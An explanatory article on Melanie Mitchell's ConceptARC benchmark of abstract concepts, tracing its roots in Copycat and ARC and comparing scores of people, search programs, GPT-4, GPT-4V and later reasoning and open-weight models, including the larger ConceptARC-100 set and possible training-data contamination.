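# ConceptARC: Melanie Mitchell's tests of abstraction in people, GPT-4 and later models

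## From Copycat to ConceptARC: how the test is built

ConceptARC is a set of 160 puzzles that test whether a person or a computer program can use a simple concept, such as "inside and outside", in many different settings. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids, before and after some change. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to new grids. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell, 2023) introduced the set and reported that people solved about nine-tenths of it, while OpenAI's language model GPT-4 solved no more than a third of the puzzles for any concept. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute in New Mexico (*Frontiers in Collective Intelligence*, 2021), has studied abstraction and analogy since the 1980s, and the test has its roots in a program she worked on then.

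### Copycat and its letter strings

Mitchell and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter built Copycat to model how people make analogies. The program works only with the alphabet and short strings of letters. In a typical puzzle, abc changes to abd, and the solver has to change ijk in the same way. Almost everyone answers ijl, because they read the change as "replace the rightmost letter by the next letter of the alphabet". Other rules fit the example equally well. "Replace the rightmost letter by d" gives ijd, and "replace every c by d" leaves ijk as it was. Hofstadter and Mitchell note in their book chapter *The Copycat Project* that people seldom offer such answers and find them weak even when they do. Since the example alone doesn't determine the rule, people rely on a shared preference for one description over the others. Copycat was an attempt to reproduce that preference in a machine.

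At the start of a run, the program has only the letters, their positions, and labels for the leftmost and rightmost letter of each string. Small pieces of code called codelets then add structure, running one at a time in a partly random order. One codelet may link i to j because j comes next in the alphabet. Others may group abc as a rising sequence, or match the c of abc with the k of ijk because both are rightmost. Another codelet writes the rule by filling in the template "Replace … by …". It favours abstract descriptions, so it usually uses "the rightmost letter" rather than "the letter c". The program then uses the matches between the strings to adapt the rule to the new string. For ijk the rule needs no change, so the answer is ijl. Chance can change the answer. On the near-identical puzzle with pqrs, Hofstadter and Mitchell (1988) report in *Conceptual Slippage and Analogy-Making*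 that the program almost always answered pqrt and on rare occasions the rigid pqrd.

In some puzzles, applying the rule literally gives a poor answer. If the target is iijjkk, changing only the last letter gives iijjkl, which ignores the pairs. The more natural answer, iijjll, treats each pair as if it were one letter. Hofstadter and Mitchell call this a conceptual slippage, in which the neighbouring concept "group of letters" replaces "letter". Copycat does this with the Slipnet, a network of about 60 concepts. The shorter the link between two concepts, the more easily one can replace the other. The links also change length during a run. When the concept "opposite" becomes active, left moves closer to right and successor moves closer to predecessor, so one reversal makes further reversals more likely.

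The string xyz is harder because z has no successor and the puzzle's alphabet does not start again at a. *The Role of Computational Temperature in a Computer Model of Concepts*, a 1989 conference paper by Mitchell and Hofstadter, follows one run on this string step by step. A variable called temperature is high when the program has built little coherent structure, and a higher temperature makes the program's choices more random. In this run, the temperature starts at 100 and falls to 76, then 71, as codelets link the letters. It is almost zero by the time the program has matched a with x, b with y and c with z. The program then tries and fails to replace z with its successor.

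The temperature jumps back to 100, which lets old structures break. The concept Z becomes highly active because it caused the trouble, and the activation spreads to "last in the alphabet" and then to "first in the alphabet". The program can now match the a in abc with the z in xyz, because a is the first letter of the alphabet and sits at the left end of its string, while z is the last letter and sits at the right end. This match causes two slippages, leftmost to rightmost and first to last. The program then regroups xyz as a string that runs backwards from z, and successor slips to predecessor. The rule becomes "replace the leftmost letter by its predecessor", and the answer is wyz.

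This run was unusual, because in 1989 the program found wyz only rarely and more often answered xyd, xyz or yyz. Mitchell (2021) also points out in *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence* that Copycat's makers built its network of concepts by hand, so the program could stretch concepts it already had but could not learn new ones.

ConceptARC tests the same kind of flexibility without specifying how a solver should achieve it. Like the letter strings, its grids form a small artificial world in which the designers can state what prior knowledge a puzzle requires. Solvers have to produce an answer rather than pick one from a list. They also have to extend concepts to new cases, as with "letter" in iijjkk.

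### What ARC supplied, and where it fell short

The grids come from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), now called ARC-AGI-1, which the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. Chollet wrote 1,000 tasks by hand and kept 200 of them secret. A task has a few demonstrations, each a pair of grids before and after a transformation, and one or more test inputs, which are grids the solver must transform in the same way. A grid can range from 1 × 1 to 30 × 30 cells, and each cell has one of ten colours (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025, *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*).

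Chollet intended the tasks to require only core knowledge, the basic notions that some psychologists believe people have from birth or early childhood. He drew on the work of Elizabeth Spelke and Katherine Kinzler, who say core knowledge covers objects, small numbers, simple geometry and agents with goals. ARC uses all of these except agents. One task may require the solver to extend a line from an object to the edge of the grid, and another to count shapes and compare the totals. As with abc and abd, the demonstrations usually fit more than one rule, so Beger and colleagues include a preference for simple rules among ARC's assumptions about solvers.

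Moskvichev and colleagues saw two faults in ARC as a test of concepts. First, many of its tasks are hard even for people, and when nearly every program fails a test, real progress can go unnoticed. Beger and colleagues later cited an average human score of 64% on ARC's public evaluation set, which supports the point about difficulty. Second, ARC does not group its tasks by concept. If a program solves one task about counting, it may be able to count and compare, or it may have used some other procedure that happens to work on that grid. Testing it on a range of tasks built on the same concept might show which.

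### The trial of 2022

Odouard and Mitchell had tried this remedy a year earlier in *Evaluating Understanding on Conceptual Abstraction Benchmarks*, mainly on RAVEN, a set of 70,000 machine-made puzzles named after the intelligence test that inspired it. Each puzzle shows a three-by-three array of figures with one missing, and the solver picks the missing figure from eight candidates. People average 84%, and several neural networks had scored higher. Those scores were already suspect because, as Mitchell recounts, another group had trained a network on the eight candidates alone and it reached about 90%. The wrong candidates were all small variations on the right one, so the network could find the answer by picking the candidate with the most common features.

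Odouard and Mitchell chose two networks, MRNet and SCL, that could not use this trick because their design kept them from comparing the candidate answers with each other. After training on 30,000 puzzles, MRNet solved 73% of ordinary test puzzles and SCL solved 89%. The researchers then wrote 210 new puzzles about sameness and 80 about progression, two concepts that had appeared in the training puzzles. MRNet fell to 49% on sameness and 44% on progression, and SCL fell to 62% and 68%. The ordinary test scores had overstated how well the networks could use these concepts.

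Odouard and Mitchell ran a smaller version on ARC with the program that had come second in a 2020 competition on Kaggle, a site for data-science contests. It had solved 19% of the hidden ARC tasks. They looked at tasks it had solved, identified the concepts involved, and wrote variations on two of them. The program solved four of the 14 variations on "top and bottom" (29%) and one of the 12 on "boundary" (8%). The researchers offer these small samples only as an illustration. They also hadn't tested people on any of the new puzzles, so the variations may simply have been harder. ConceptARC addressed both problems with a larger set of tasks and human participants.

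### Sixteen concepts and 480 test inputs

Moskvichev and colleagues chose sixteen concepts, each central to at least one of Chollet's published tasks, and wrote a concept group of ten new tasks for each by hand. Every task has three test inputs, which gives 30 per group and 480 in all. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, note that each task has two to four demonstrations. They sort the concepts into eight that describe a property or relation that picks out part of the grid and eight that name something to do to it.

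| Property or relation | Operation |
|---|---|
| Above and Below | Clean Up |
| Center | Complete Shape |
| Filled and Not Filled | Copy |
| Horizontal and Vertical | Count |
| Inside and Outside | Extend To Boundary |
| Same and Different | Extract Objects |
| Top and Bottom 2D | Move To Boundary |
| Top and Bottom 3D | Order |

Tasks in the "3D" group involve shapes that appear to lie on top of one another. A task's group indicates the main concept it tests, but the task may use other concepts too. For example, a task that requires counting the objects inside a container draws on both "Count" and "Inside and Outside".

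Three tasks on sameness, given as an example in the 2023 paper, show how much the tasks in a group can differ. In the first, the grid holds several objects, and the output keeps only those with the same shape. In the second, the grid holds lines, and the output keeps only those that run in the same direction. In the third, a grey line divides the grid into two parts. If the parts are identical, the output contains both, and if they differ, it contains only the left-hand one. A routine for comparing the shapes of objects would solve the first task but help little with the second. The concept stays the same while the things it applies to change from objects to lines to whole regions, much as a pair of letters takes over the role of a single letter in Copycat's puzzles.

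Besides the 160 tasks, ConceptARC includes some minimal tasks, which are the simplest uses of the concepts that the designers could devise. Moskvichev and colleagues mixed a few into each participant's session to check attention, and left them out of the scores.

An answer counts only if the grid's dimensions and the colour of every cell are right, so a solver that has the right idea but gets one cell wrong earns nothing. In 2023 people and programs had three guesses at each test input, and one correct guess was enough. The studies of 2025 and 2026 count only the first guess, so their figures are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. ConceptARC credits each test input separately, whereas the Kaggle competition credited a task only when a program had solved all of its test inputs.

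People see the puzzles as coloured grids and build their answers in an on-screen editor. Language models usually receive them as text, with a digit from 0 to 9 for each colour. Black is 0, blue is 1 and red is 2, so the row red, blue, black, blue becomes [2 1 0 1], and a grid becomes a stack of such rows. Black normally means background or an empty cell. Models reply in the same code. The digits are meant as arbitrary labels, but unlike colours, they have an order, and some later models based their rules on that order.

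### Known flaws

Moskvichev and colleagues acknowledge that the set is small. Each concept has 30 test inputs, so one answer changes its score by more than three percentage points. Those inputs cover only ten rules, with three inputs per rule, so small differences between concepts mean little. Moskvichev and colleagues wrote the tasks by hand because they doubted that a program could invent varied ones unless it already understood the concept. Mondorf and colleagues have since built a generator that produces thousands of tasks, though people wrote the constraints that tie each task to its concept and reviewed the tasks in the published set. They also note that the original tasks have been public since 2023, so recent models may have been trained on them.

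A few tasks are ambiguous, with more than one reasonable answer to a test input. In a few others the correct output is a copy of the input, which a program can get right by default. Moskvichev and colleagues reply that such a shortcut is very unlikely to work on most of the tasks in a concept group. This is a good defence against a program that relies on a single shortcut, but it is weaker against a solver that can find a different unintended rule for each task. That possibility mattered little with the programs of 2023 but matters more with recent models.

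Beger and colleagues later also found a misplaced cell in task 5 of the "Order" group. The task accounts for three of the 480 test inputs, and leaving it out barely changes the scores.

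## The 2023 studies: people, search programs, GPT-4 and GPT-4V

Mitchell and her co-authors ran two studies with ConceptARC in 2023. In May they compared people with GPT-4 and with the two best programs from the 2020 Kaggle contest. In November they gave GPT-4 fuller instructions and also tested GPT-4V, a version that accepts pictures. People scored far higher than every machine, but the size of the gap depends partly on differences in the conditions under which people and machines were tested.

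### The human experiment

Moskvichev and colleagues recruited 482 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific, two websites that pay people for short online jobs. After solving a task, participants had to explain their solution in English before moving on, so the researchers recruited only in the United States on Mechanical Turk and in the United States and Britain on Prolific. A session took about 45 minutes and usually contained 17 tasks. Two were practice tasks with unlimited attempts and three were minimal tasks, which left 12 that counted towards the results. Participants saw only one of the three test inputs for each task and had three attempts at it.

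The researchers excluded 67 participants, leaving 415. Twelve had failed at least two of their minimal tasks, and the other 55 had left their explanations blank or written something meaningless, such as "Nice". The exclusions included 63 of the 267 participants from Mechanical Turk and 4 of the 215 from Prolific. Typically, 8 to 14 of the remaining people attempted each test input.

These participants solved 91% of the test inputs on average. Their scores by concept ranged from 83% on "Order" to 97% on "Clean Up", with 90% or more on 11 of the 16 concepts. Having three attempts helped considerably, since Beger and colleagues later put people's first-guess accuracy at 73%.

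Dropping 67 people could have inflated the average. Moskvichev and colleagues argue that pretending to fail a task was always quicker than trying to solve it, so unmotivated participants' answers would have been poor evidence of how hard the tasks were. Even if all 67 had stayed in and solved nothing, the average would have fallen only to about 78% (0.91 × 415 ÷ 482), well above the 52% that the best machine scored on the same test inputs.

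### How the Kaggle programs search

Each of the two Kaggle programs looks for a sequence of grid operations that turns every demonstration's input into its output, then applies the same sequence to the test input. The programmers wrote a fixed set of operations, and the programs do not learn concepts from examples. If the hidden rule is "keep the largest object and flip it", a program could split the grid into objects, pick the one with the most coloured cells and reflect it. There are too many possible sequences to try them all, so the programs use rules of thumb to decide which to try, a method called heuristic search.

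The first-place program has 142 operations. One separates the background from the objects, defined as connected cells of the same colour, and others rotate or reflect a grid. The second-place program has 50 operations and uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and recombines the more promising candidates. Both programs did better when they also used altered copies of the demonstrations, such as copies with the grids flipped along the diagonal or the colours swapped.

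In the contest, the two programs had solved 21% and 19% of the hidden ARC tasks. On ConceptARC, the first program solved 52% of the test inputs, according to the November paper, although its scores for the separate concepts average 51%. The second averaged 28%. Moskvichev and colleagues attributed the higher scores to the easier tasks, which also revealed a difference between the programs that the contest had not shown, as the gap grew from two percentage points to about 23.

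Both programs' accuracy varied widely by concept. The first solved 77% of "Extend To Boundary" but only 23% of "Copy". The second solved 57% of "Top and Bottom 2D" but only 1 of the 30 test inputs in "Top and Bottom 3D". A search can succeed only if the programmer has supplied suitable operations, so these differences may reflect which operations each program had more than how difficult the concepts are.

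### GPT-4's first test

GPT-4 had no special training for these puzzles. Moskvichev and colleagues gave it the grids as rows of digits, with a short prompt and no solved example. They set its temperature, which controls how randomly a language model chooses each next word, to 0, so it almost always picked the most likely one. GPT-4 solved 19% of the test inputs. It did best on the concept "Center", at 33%, and worst on "Extract Objects", where it solved one of 30. Every reply was in the correct format, so formatting errors did not cause the low score.

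GPT-4 still did as well as the first Kaggle program on "Copy" and "Order". It also beat the second program on four concepts, including "Horizontal and Vertical", where it solved 27% to the program's 10%.

The 19% is hard to compare with the human score because Moskvichev and colleagues do not explain in their May preprint how they obtained the three guesses that GPT-4, like everyone else, was supposed to have. If they sent the same prompt three times at temperature 0, the answers would have been nearly identical and GPT-4 would in effect have had one guess. At a temperature of 0.5, where repeated answers vary more, it solved 25%.

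### Near misses and other errors

Moskvichev and colleagues also looked at a sample of wrong answers. Some people had been careless and, for instance, made the output grid one row too large. Others had given up and submitted a blank grid or a copy of the input. Others had clearly understood the concept but made a mistake in applying it. In one "Copy" task, a participant correctly copied a green and red object into a blue rectangle but then deleted the original. In an "Extend To Boundary" task, another participant correctly extended the line to the edge but also turned the original object into a solid rectangle.

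The first-place Kaggle program's answers to the same two test inputs showed no sign of copying an object or extending a line. In general, the researchers found the errors of the Kaggle programs and GPT-4 harder to classify than people's. They also cite a 2021 study by Aysja Johnson and colleagues, which found the same contrast between people's near misses and the first-place program's errors. In that study, 95 people averaged about 84% on 40 of the original ARC tasks.

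Since a nearly correct grid is marked wrong, the scores may understate how often people grasped the concept. But Moskvichev and colleagues did not report how many errors of each kind there were, or describe any check for machine answers that were wrong in only a cell or two. The contrast between human and machine errors rests on a few examples and the researchers' interpretation of them.

### A fuller prompt

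GPT-4 might have failed because the short prompt didn't explain the puzzles properly. In *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks*, Mitchell, Palmarini and Moskvichev (2023) accepted that the prompt had been too simple and repeated the test with a better one. They told GPT-4 that a single rule linked each input to its output and that 0 meant an empty cell. They also listed ideas that might be relevant, such as counting, symmetry, containment and copying, and included one solved task. When GPT-4 answered wrongly, they told it so and asked again, allowing up to three guesses.

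GPT-4 now solved 33% of the test inputs at both temperatures. The table gives three-guess accuracy in per cent, with GPT-4 at temperature 0.

| Concept | People | First Kaggle program | Second Kaggle program | GPT-4, short prompt | GPT-4, fuller prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above and Below | 90 | 70 | 33 | 23 | 50 |
| Center | 94 | 50 | 20 | 33 | 37 |
| Clean Up | 97 | 50 | 20 | 20 | 43 |
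| Complete Shape | 85 | 47 | 30 | 23 | 47 |
| Copy | 94 | 23 | 27 | 23 | 37 |
| Count | 88 | 60 | 40 | 13 | 27 |
| Extend To Boundary | 93 | 77 | 47 | 7 | 20 |
| Extract Objects | 86 | 43 | 43 | 3 | 13 |
| Filled and Not Filled | 96 | 73 | 43 | 17 | 27 |
| Horizontal and Vertical | 91 | 43 | 10 | 27 | 33 |
| Inside and Outside | 91 | 57 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Move To Boundary | 91 | 37 | 30 | 20 | 23 |
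| Order | 83 | 27 | 23 | 27 | 27 |
| Same and Different | 88 | 53 | 17 | 17 | 23 |
| Top and Bottom 2D | 95 | 60 | 57 | 23 | 60 |
| Top and Bottom 3D | 93 | 50 | 3 | 20 | 30 |
| All concepts | 91 | 52 | 28 | 19 | 33 |

The objection was partly right. The first study had clearly understated what GPT-4 could do. Its score on "Top and Bottom 2D" rose from 23% to 60%, and it overtook the first Kaggle program on "Copy". But it did not improve on "Order" and still trailed people by 58 percentage points overall. The gain also can't be attributed entirely to the prompt, because the November study used a version of GPT-4 released in June, after the first study had appeared. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that other prompts might raise the score further.

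They also ran the 48 minimal tasks, which the first study had used only to check attention. GPT-4 solved 69% of them at temperature 0 and 65% at 0.5, while the first Kaggle program solved 81% and people 95%. The human figure covers all 482 recruits, including those the first study had excluded. This gives some further reassurance about the exclusions, although these are the easiest puzzles in the set. GPT-4's scores indicate that it understood how ARC puzzles work and could often apply a concept in its simplest form. Its accuracy fell much more than people's did when the tasks became more varied.

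### Pictures instead of digits

People saw coloured grids while GPT-4 read rows of digits, which may have put the model at a disadvantage. A vertical line that people can see at a glance appears in the text version as a digit repeated at the same position in successive rows, and the solver has to work out that these positions line up. Before GPT-4 came out, Mitchell had written in a blog post, *Why the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus is interesting and important for AI*, that ARC tasks are visual and therefore unsuited to text-only language models.

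In principle, GPT-4V made a fairer comparison possible. Mitchell and colleagues tested it on only the 48 minimal tasks because the full set would have cost too much. They first tried putting a whole task into one picture, then each demonstration into one picture, but GPT-4V got nothing right. It solved some tasks when each grid had its own picture, so they used that arrangement. Because GPT-4V could not reliably convert a picture into colour names or digits, the researchers asked it to describe the output grid in words and give its dimensions.

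GPT-4V solved 23% of the minimal tasks when given the same solved example as before, now in pictures. Some of its wrong descriptions contained details from the example, which suggested that the example was causing errors. The researchers then removed the example and showed the demonstrations one at a time, letting GPT-4V comment on each. It solved 25%, one more task than before. Only seven tasks were solved in both rounds, so the set-up strongly affected which tasks GPT-4V got right.

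Verbal answers are harder to mark than grids, which can be checked cell by cell. Someone has to decide whether a description such as "the same pink object, shifted one cell to the right" is accurate and complete. Mitchell and colleagues marked GPT-4V only on whether its description matched the output grid, not on whether it stated the right rule. They do not report having a second person mark the answers independently. Still, marking errors would have to be very common to account for a drop from 69% to 23%.

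*Phenomenal Yet Puzzling* (2023) describes a separate experiment that avoided the problem. It used MiniARC, a set of 150 similar puzzles on five-by-five grids. GPT-4V saw pictures but had to answer in digits, and it again did significantly worse than GPT-4 did with text. It also did worse when the pictures showed colours than when they showed numbers.

That last result suggests that GPT-4V had trouble seeing the grids. A model that misreads the colours in a picture will fail the task however well it can reason about inside and outside. GPT-4V's low scores therefore don't support the idea that pictures would have brought GPT-4 close to human accuracy. They are also poor evidence of how well it grasps the concepts, for which the text scores are a better guide.

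Palmarini and Mitchell (2024) followed this up in *Abstract Understanding of Core-Knowledge Concepts* by giving GPT-4V tasks as pictures, as text, and as a mixture of the two. The tasks covered objects and their motion, spatial relationships and small numbers. Palmarini and Mitchell concluded that GPT-4V was still less flexible than people at relating different situations through new abstractions.

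### The dispute over letter strings

GPT-4's weak results on ConceptARC contrasted with an earlier finding about its predecessor, GPT-3. The psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu had reported that GPT-3, without any special training, matched or exceeded people on several kinds of analogy problem, including letter strings of the kind that Copycat solved. Moskvichev and colleagues tested GPT-4 partly to see how far this finding extended, and they modelled their short prompt on the one Webb and his colleagues had used.

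The grids may have been a harder format for a language model. Or the models may have done well on letter strings partly because the material was familiar, since puzzles such as abc and abd had been in print since the 1980s. Mitchell and colleagues describe some researchers' view that language models rely on "approximate retrieval", matching a new problem to patterns in their training data instead of working out a general rule. On that view, a model should do well on problems that resemble its training data and worse on unfamiliar ones, even when the reasoning required is the same.

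Martha Lewis and Mitchell tested this prediction in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) by giving people and GPT models altered versions of the letter-string problems. People's scores changed little, but the models' scores fell. This weakens the claim that GPT-3 had matched human analogy-making in general, since the match depended on the form of the problems. It does less to explain the ConceptARC results, because GPT-4 had trouble with those puzzles in their original form.

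### What the authors claimed in 2023

In their preprint of 11 May 2023, Moskvichev and colleagues called the ARC domain "a wide-open challenge for AI" and wrote that no system was yet close to human accuracy on it. The 12 May version of *AI Models of Conceptual Abstraction and Analogy-Making*, a description of a research project on Mitchell's website, went further, stating that no current system was "anywhere close" to forming humanlike abstractions or analogies. In November Mitchell and colleagues wrote that "a large gap in basic abstract reasoning still remains" between people and the best AI systems. These claims about the systems of 2023 fit the results well as statements about scores on the puzzles. Whether the results also support the broader wording about reasoning depends on how far one accepts ConceptARC as a measure of reasoning.

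Moskvichev and colleagues doubted that the kind of heuristic search used in the Kaggle competition would "achieve anything like human performance" on ARC, even with many more grid operations. The programmer who won first place wrote that he did not feel his solution "brings us closer to AGI" (artificial general intelligence). These doubts were about heuristic search and implied nothing about language models.

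Mitchell wrote in her blog post that larger language models, or ones that handle pictures as well as text, might eventually solve such problems, "but I remain skeptical". By November she and her co-authors had tested one of each, GPT-4 and GPT-4V. They expected GPT-4V to do considerably worse than text-only GPT-4 on the full set too, but left open whether a different prompt or presentation of the grids would improve either model's score.

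## How later models scored on the same sixteen concepts

Later models' scores count only the first guess, so the comparable human score is 73%, not the 91% that people reached within three guesses. Beger and colleagues obtained the 73% figure from unpublished data from the 2023 experiment.

GPT-4 also had three guesses when it scored 33%, so its first-guess score was at most 33%. A later model that solves 77% on its first guess therefore scores at least 44 percentage points higher than GPT-4 did.

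### Reasoning models on the text version

In October 2025 Beger and colleagues published scores for OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. All three are reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before they answer. Each model received the 480 test inputs in separate requests and had to state the rule in words and give the output grid. On the first guess o3 solved 77.1%, Gemini 66.0% and Claude 60.2%, so only o3 scored above the human average.

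Models without this kind of training had made no such progress. OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 14.6% of the text version, and Llama 4 Scout and Qwen 2.5 VL 72B each solved less than 10%, even with a prompt to write down some reasoning before the answer. Longer reasoning also helped o3, which solved 68.3% at its low-effort setting and 77.1% at medium. Beger and colleagues couldn't afford to test the high setting, so o3 may be able to score higher.

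Part of Claude's shortfall came from formatting. Beger and colleagues followed the marking rules of the ARC contests, which require answers in exactly the form the prompt requests. Claude often put brackets around the rows or commas between them. If such answers count, its score rises from 60.2% to 72.5%, practically the same as people's, while the scores of o3 and Gemini don't change. The higher figure is surely fairer for a test of concepts, since formatting has nothing to do with understanding a concept such as inside and outside.

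In a single run, o3's lead over people was about 20 of the 480 test inputs. Beger and colleagues also ran each of the three models three times on a subset of 48 test inputs, where o3 averaged 74.3% (95% confidence interval 70.8% to 77.8%). It seems safer to call o3 level with people than ahead of them.

A year later, models' lead over people was no longer in doubt. In November 2026, Mondorf and colleagues reported scores on the original ConceptARC for eight open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Averaged over three runs, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B solved 86.7% of the tasks on the first guess and Google's Gemma4-31B solved 79.0%. Qwen3.5-27B beat people by almost 14 percentage points, and its score varied by only about one point between runs.

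Mondorf and colleagues used the short prompt from the first 2023 study, with which GPT-4 had solved 19%, so a better prompt can't account for this. Size doesn't account for it either. The newer Qwen3.5-9B solved 70.6%, while Qwen3-32B, from the previous generation, solved 25.6% despite having more than three times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Some of that difference may be because the newer models could write about 49,000 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning before they had to answer, while Qwen3-32B could write about 20,000.

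The comparison between Qwen3.5-27B and o3 is looser because Mondorf and colleagues accepted several answer formats, used a different prompt and did not ask for a rule. But o3 lost no points for formatting at medium effort, so marking its answers more leniently would not have closed the gap.

### Where the gains were large and where they were small

The table compares scores on six concepts, in per cent. GPT-4's scores come from the fuller prompt of November 2023, and o3's from a run at medium effort in which it could write and run Python code. In that run, o3 scored slightly lower than it did without Python.

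| Concept | GPT-4, 2023 (text, three guesses) | o3 (text, first guess) | Qwen3.5-27B (text, first guess) | People (images, first guess) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Up | 43 | 47 | 74 | 89 |
| Count | 27 | 80 | 91 | 61 |
| Extract Objects | 13 | 77 | 83 | 67 |
| Inside and Outside | 30 | 80 | 80 | 68 |
| Same and Different | 23 | 83 | 96 | 68 |
| Top and Bottom 3D | 30 | 53 | 79 | 70 |
| All sixteen concepts | 33 | 76 | 87 | 73 |

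Beger and colleagues give two conflicting human figures for "Order" and for "Move To Boundary", which leaves fourteen concepts to compare. o3 beat people on nine of these, and Qwen3.5-27B beat them on thirteen, all except "Clean Up", where the solver has to remove stray cells or repair a damaged pattern. o3's gain over GPT-4 was also smallest on "Clean Up", although GPT-4 was allowed three guesses.

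Beger and colleagues attribute the contrast between "Clean Up" and "Count" to the size of the answer. The answer to a "Count" task is often a single short row or column whose length gives the number of objects. A "Clean Up" answer is the whole grid with a few cells changed, and one incorrect digit makes it wrong. Some people began their written explanations with "Press the Copy button", a reference to the on-screen editor, so they could presumably copy the input and change only the faulty cells. The models had to write out every cell, so some of people's advantage on "Clean Up" may come from the editor.

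On "Count", people solved 61% at the first guess but 88% within three, so many of their first errors probably came from slips or from doubts about what form the answer should take. The models' leads of 19 and 30 points on this concept may therefore reflect greater accuracy more than a better grasp of number.

### The same puzzles as pictures

All of these model scores come from the text version. Beger and colleagues also gave the three reasoning models the puzzles as images, one showing the demonstrations and another the test input, and asked for the answer in digits. Accuracy fell sharply, and at medium effort o3 solved 5.6% of the test inputs, Claude 5.2% and Gemini 4.2%. People, who also worked from images, solved 73%.

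When the models could run Python, o3 rose to 29.2%, but Claude reached only 6.9% and Gemini 5.8%. The models often ran computer-vision software on the image, for example to count the grid's rows and columns. Without Python, more reasoning did not improve o3's score on images (6.7% at low effort, 5.6% at medium), though it had added almost nine points on text. This is what one would expect if o3 was misreading the images, since more reasoning about a misread grid would not correct the misread cells.

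Beger and colleagues checked this by searching the answers by hand for errors that seemed to come at least partly from perception, such as a grid with the wrong dimensions, an object placed slightly off, or a colour matched to the wrong digit. Even with Python available, they found such errors in 49% of o3's answers, 60% of Claude's and 77% of Gemini's. Since o3 got 71% of the test inputs wrong in that setting, misreading played some part in roughly two-thirds of its failures. Deciding what caused an error takes judgement, and a model can both misread a grid and have the wrong rule.

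*Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* (2025) reports similar results on three other sets of abstract visual puzzles, including MiniARC. Its experiments tried to separate perception from reasoning, and an inspection of the models' written reasoning traced about 80% of the failures to perception. The image scores are therefore a poor measure of whether a model can use a concept, as GPT-4V's were in 2023. They do show that a model that matched people on the text version could not do the task with images, as people do.

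These image results are for models from the first half of 2025, and newer models may well be better at reading grids from pictures. Beger and colleagues did not test newer models on ConceptARC, and Mondorf and colleagues used only text. Image scores for 2026 models do not seem to have been published.

### ConceptARC-100: sixteen hundred new tasks

Because the original set is small and public, Mondorf and colleagues used their task generator to build a larger one, ConceptARC-100, with 100 new tasks for each of the sixteen concepts.

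The generator assembles each task from three parts. A layout describes the scene, such as a hollow yellow rectangle with small red markers in and around it. A selector picks out part of the scene, such as the objects inside the rectangle. An action changes that part, for instance by colouring it green. Together, these examples make an "Inside and Outside" task. If the selector instead picks the objects above a reference object, the same action makes an "Above and Below" task.

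Each concept limits which parts can be combined. Concepts that describe a property or relation mainly restrict the selector, so every "Inside and Outside" task has to select by containment, while concepts that name an operation, such as "Count", mainly restrict the action. The parts also have to be compatible. For example, a selector for what is inside a container only works with a layout that has a container. The generator leaves out programs that match an original ConceptARC task and rejects trivial results.

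Each task in ConceptARC-100 is a small program that can generate any number of examples. The benchmark has 1,600 tasks, each with three demonstrations and ten test inputs, for a total of 16,000 test inputs. A reviewer found 6.2% of the tasks faulty, either because the rule was inconsistent or because the demonstrations left it ambiguous. After corrections, all but four tasks passed a second review, and Mondorf and colleagues revised those four too. An annotator who did not know the intended concepts named the right one for 97% of the tasks.

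Scores on the new set were much lower. Qwen3.5-27B solved 63.5% of the test inputs, down from 86.7% on the original tasks, and Gemma4-31B solved 58.0%, down from 79.0%. The average over all eight models fell from 54% to 31%. Qwen3.5-27B solved at least one of the ten test inputs on 93% of the tasks, but all ten on only 23%.

### Why the scores fell

Mondorf and colleagues suspect that recent models were trained on the original tasks. After reviewing both sets, they judged the new tasks easier than the old ones, or at least no harder, so lower scores on the new set surprised them. If the training data included the old tasks and their answers, the 86.7% would overstate how well Qwen3.5-27B solves unfamiliar puzzles.

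This argument depends on the new tasks being no harder, but Mondorf and colleagues report no human scores to show that. Their reviewers checked that each rule was consistent and that a solver could infer it, and their annotator labelled the concepts. Neither check measured how often people seeing the tasks for the first time solve them.

The pattern across concepts is also hard to explain if exposure was the main cause. Qwen3.5-27B fell by only two points on "Complete Shape" (79% to 77%) and by 15 on "Center" (98% to 83%), but it fell from 91% to 33% on "Count" and from 96% to 36% on "Same and Different". Memory of the old answers should have raised the old scores on most concepts, and it is hard to see why it would have helped so much more with sameness than with completing shapes. The uneven losses suggest that the new tasks for some concepts require something different.

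A change in how the answer is drawn could plausibly explain the loss on "Count". The original tasks usually show the count as a bar standing by itself, whereas the new ones draw it as a coloured bar or stripe on top of the input grid. The solver then has to reproduce the rest of the grid as well, and models had already struggled with large outputs in "Clean Up". Mondorf and colleagues raise this possibility and add that the new style may be rarer in training data. The change does not explain the equally large loss on "Same and Different". The new tasks there commonly require the solver to compare objects by shape, colour or internal structure, and nobody has yet shown which part of this models get wrong.

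Evidence from ARC, though not from ConceptARC itself, makes it plausible that training has some effect. Beger and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks twice in the usual digits and twice with a symbol such as "?" or "&" in place of each digit. Its accuracy was 77% and 81% with digits, but 63% and 67% with symbols. The puzzles were the same, so the model had probably become used to the digits through training on ARC tasks, although the experiment does not rule out that strings of punctuation may simply be harder for a language model to process. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) notes reports that o3 and Claude Opus 4.6 were trained on the public ARC-AGI-1 training tasks. Such training would help a model with ConceptARC's format even if it included no ConceptARC tasks.

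Qwen3.5-27B solved some but not all of the test inputs on 70% of the tasks, a pattern that shows more clearly with ten test inputs per task than with the original three. Either it had a rule that worked for only some cases, or it had the right rule and made mistakes applying it. A solver that knows the rule perfectly but slips on one grid in ten will get all ten right only about 35% of the time (0.9 to the tenth power). Without a human figure for comparison, 23% can't be read as the share of rules the model understood. People also slip often, judging by the gap between their first-guess and three-guess scores on the original test.

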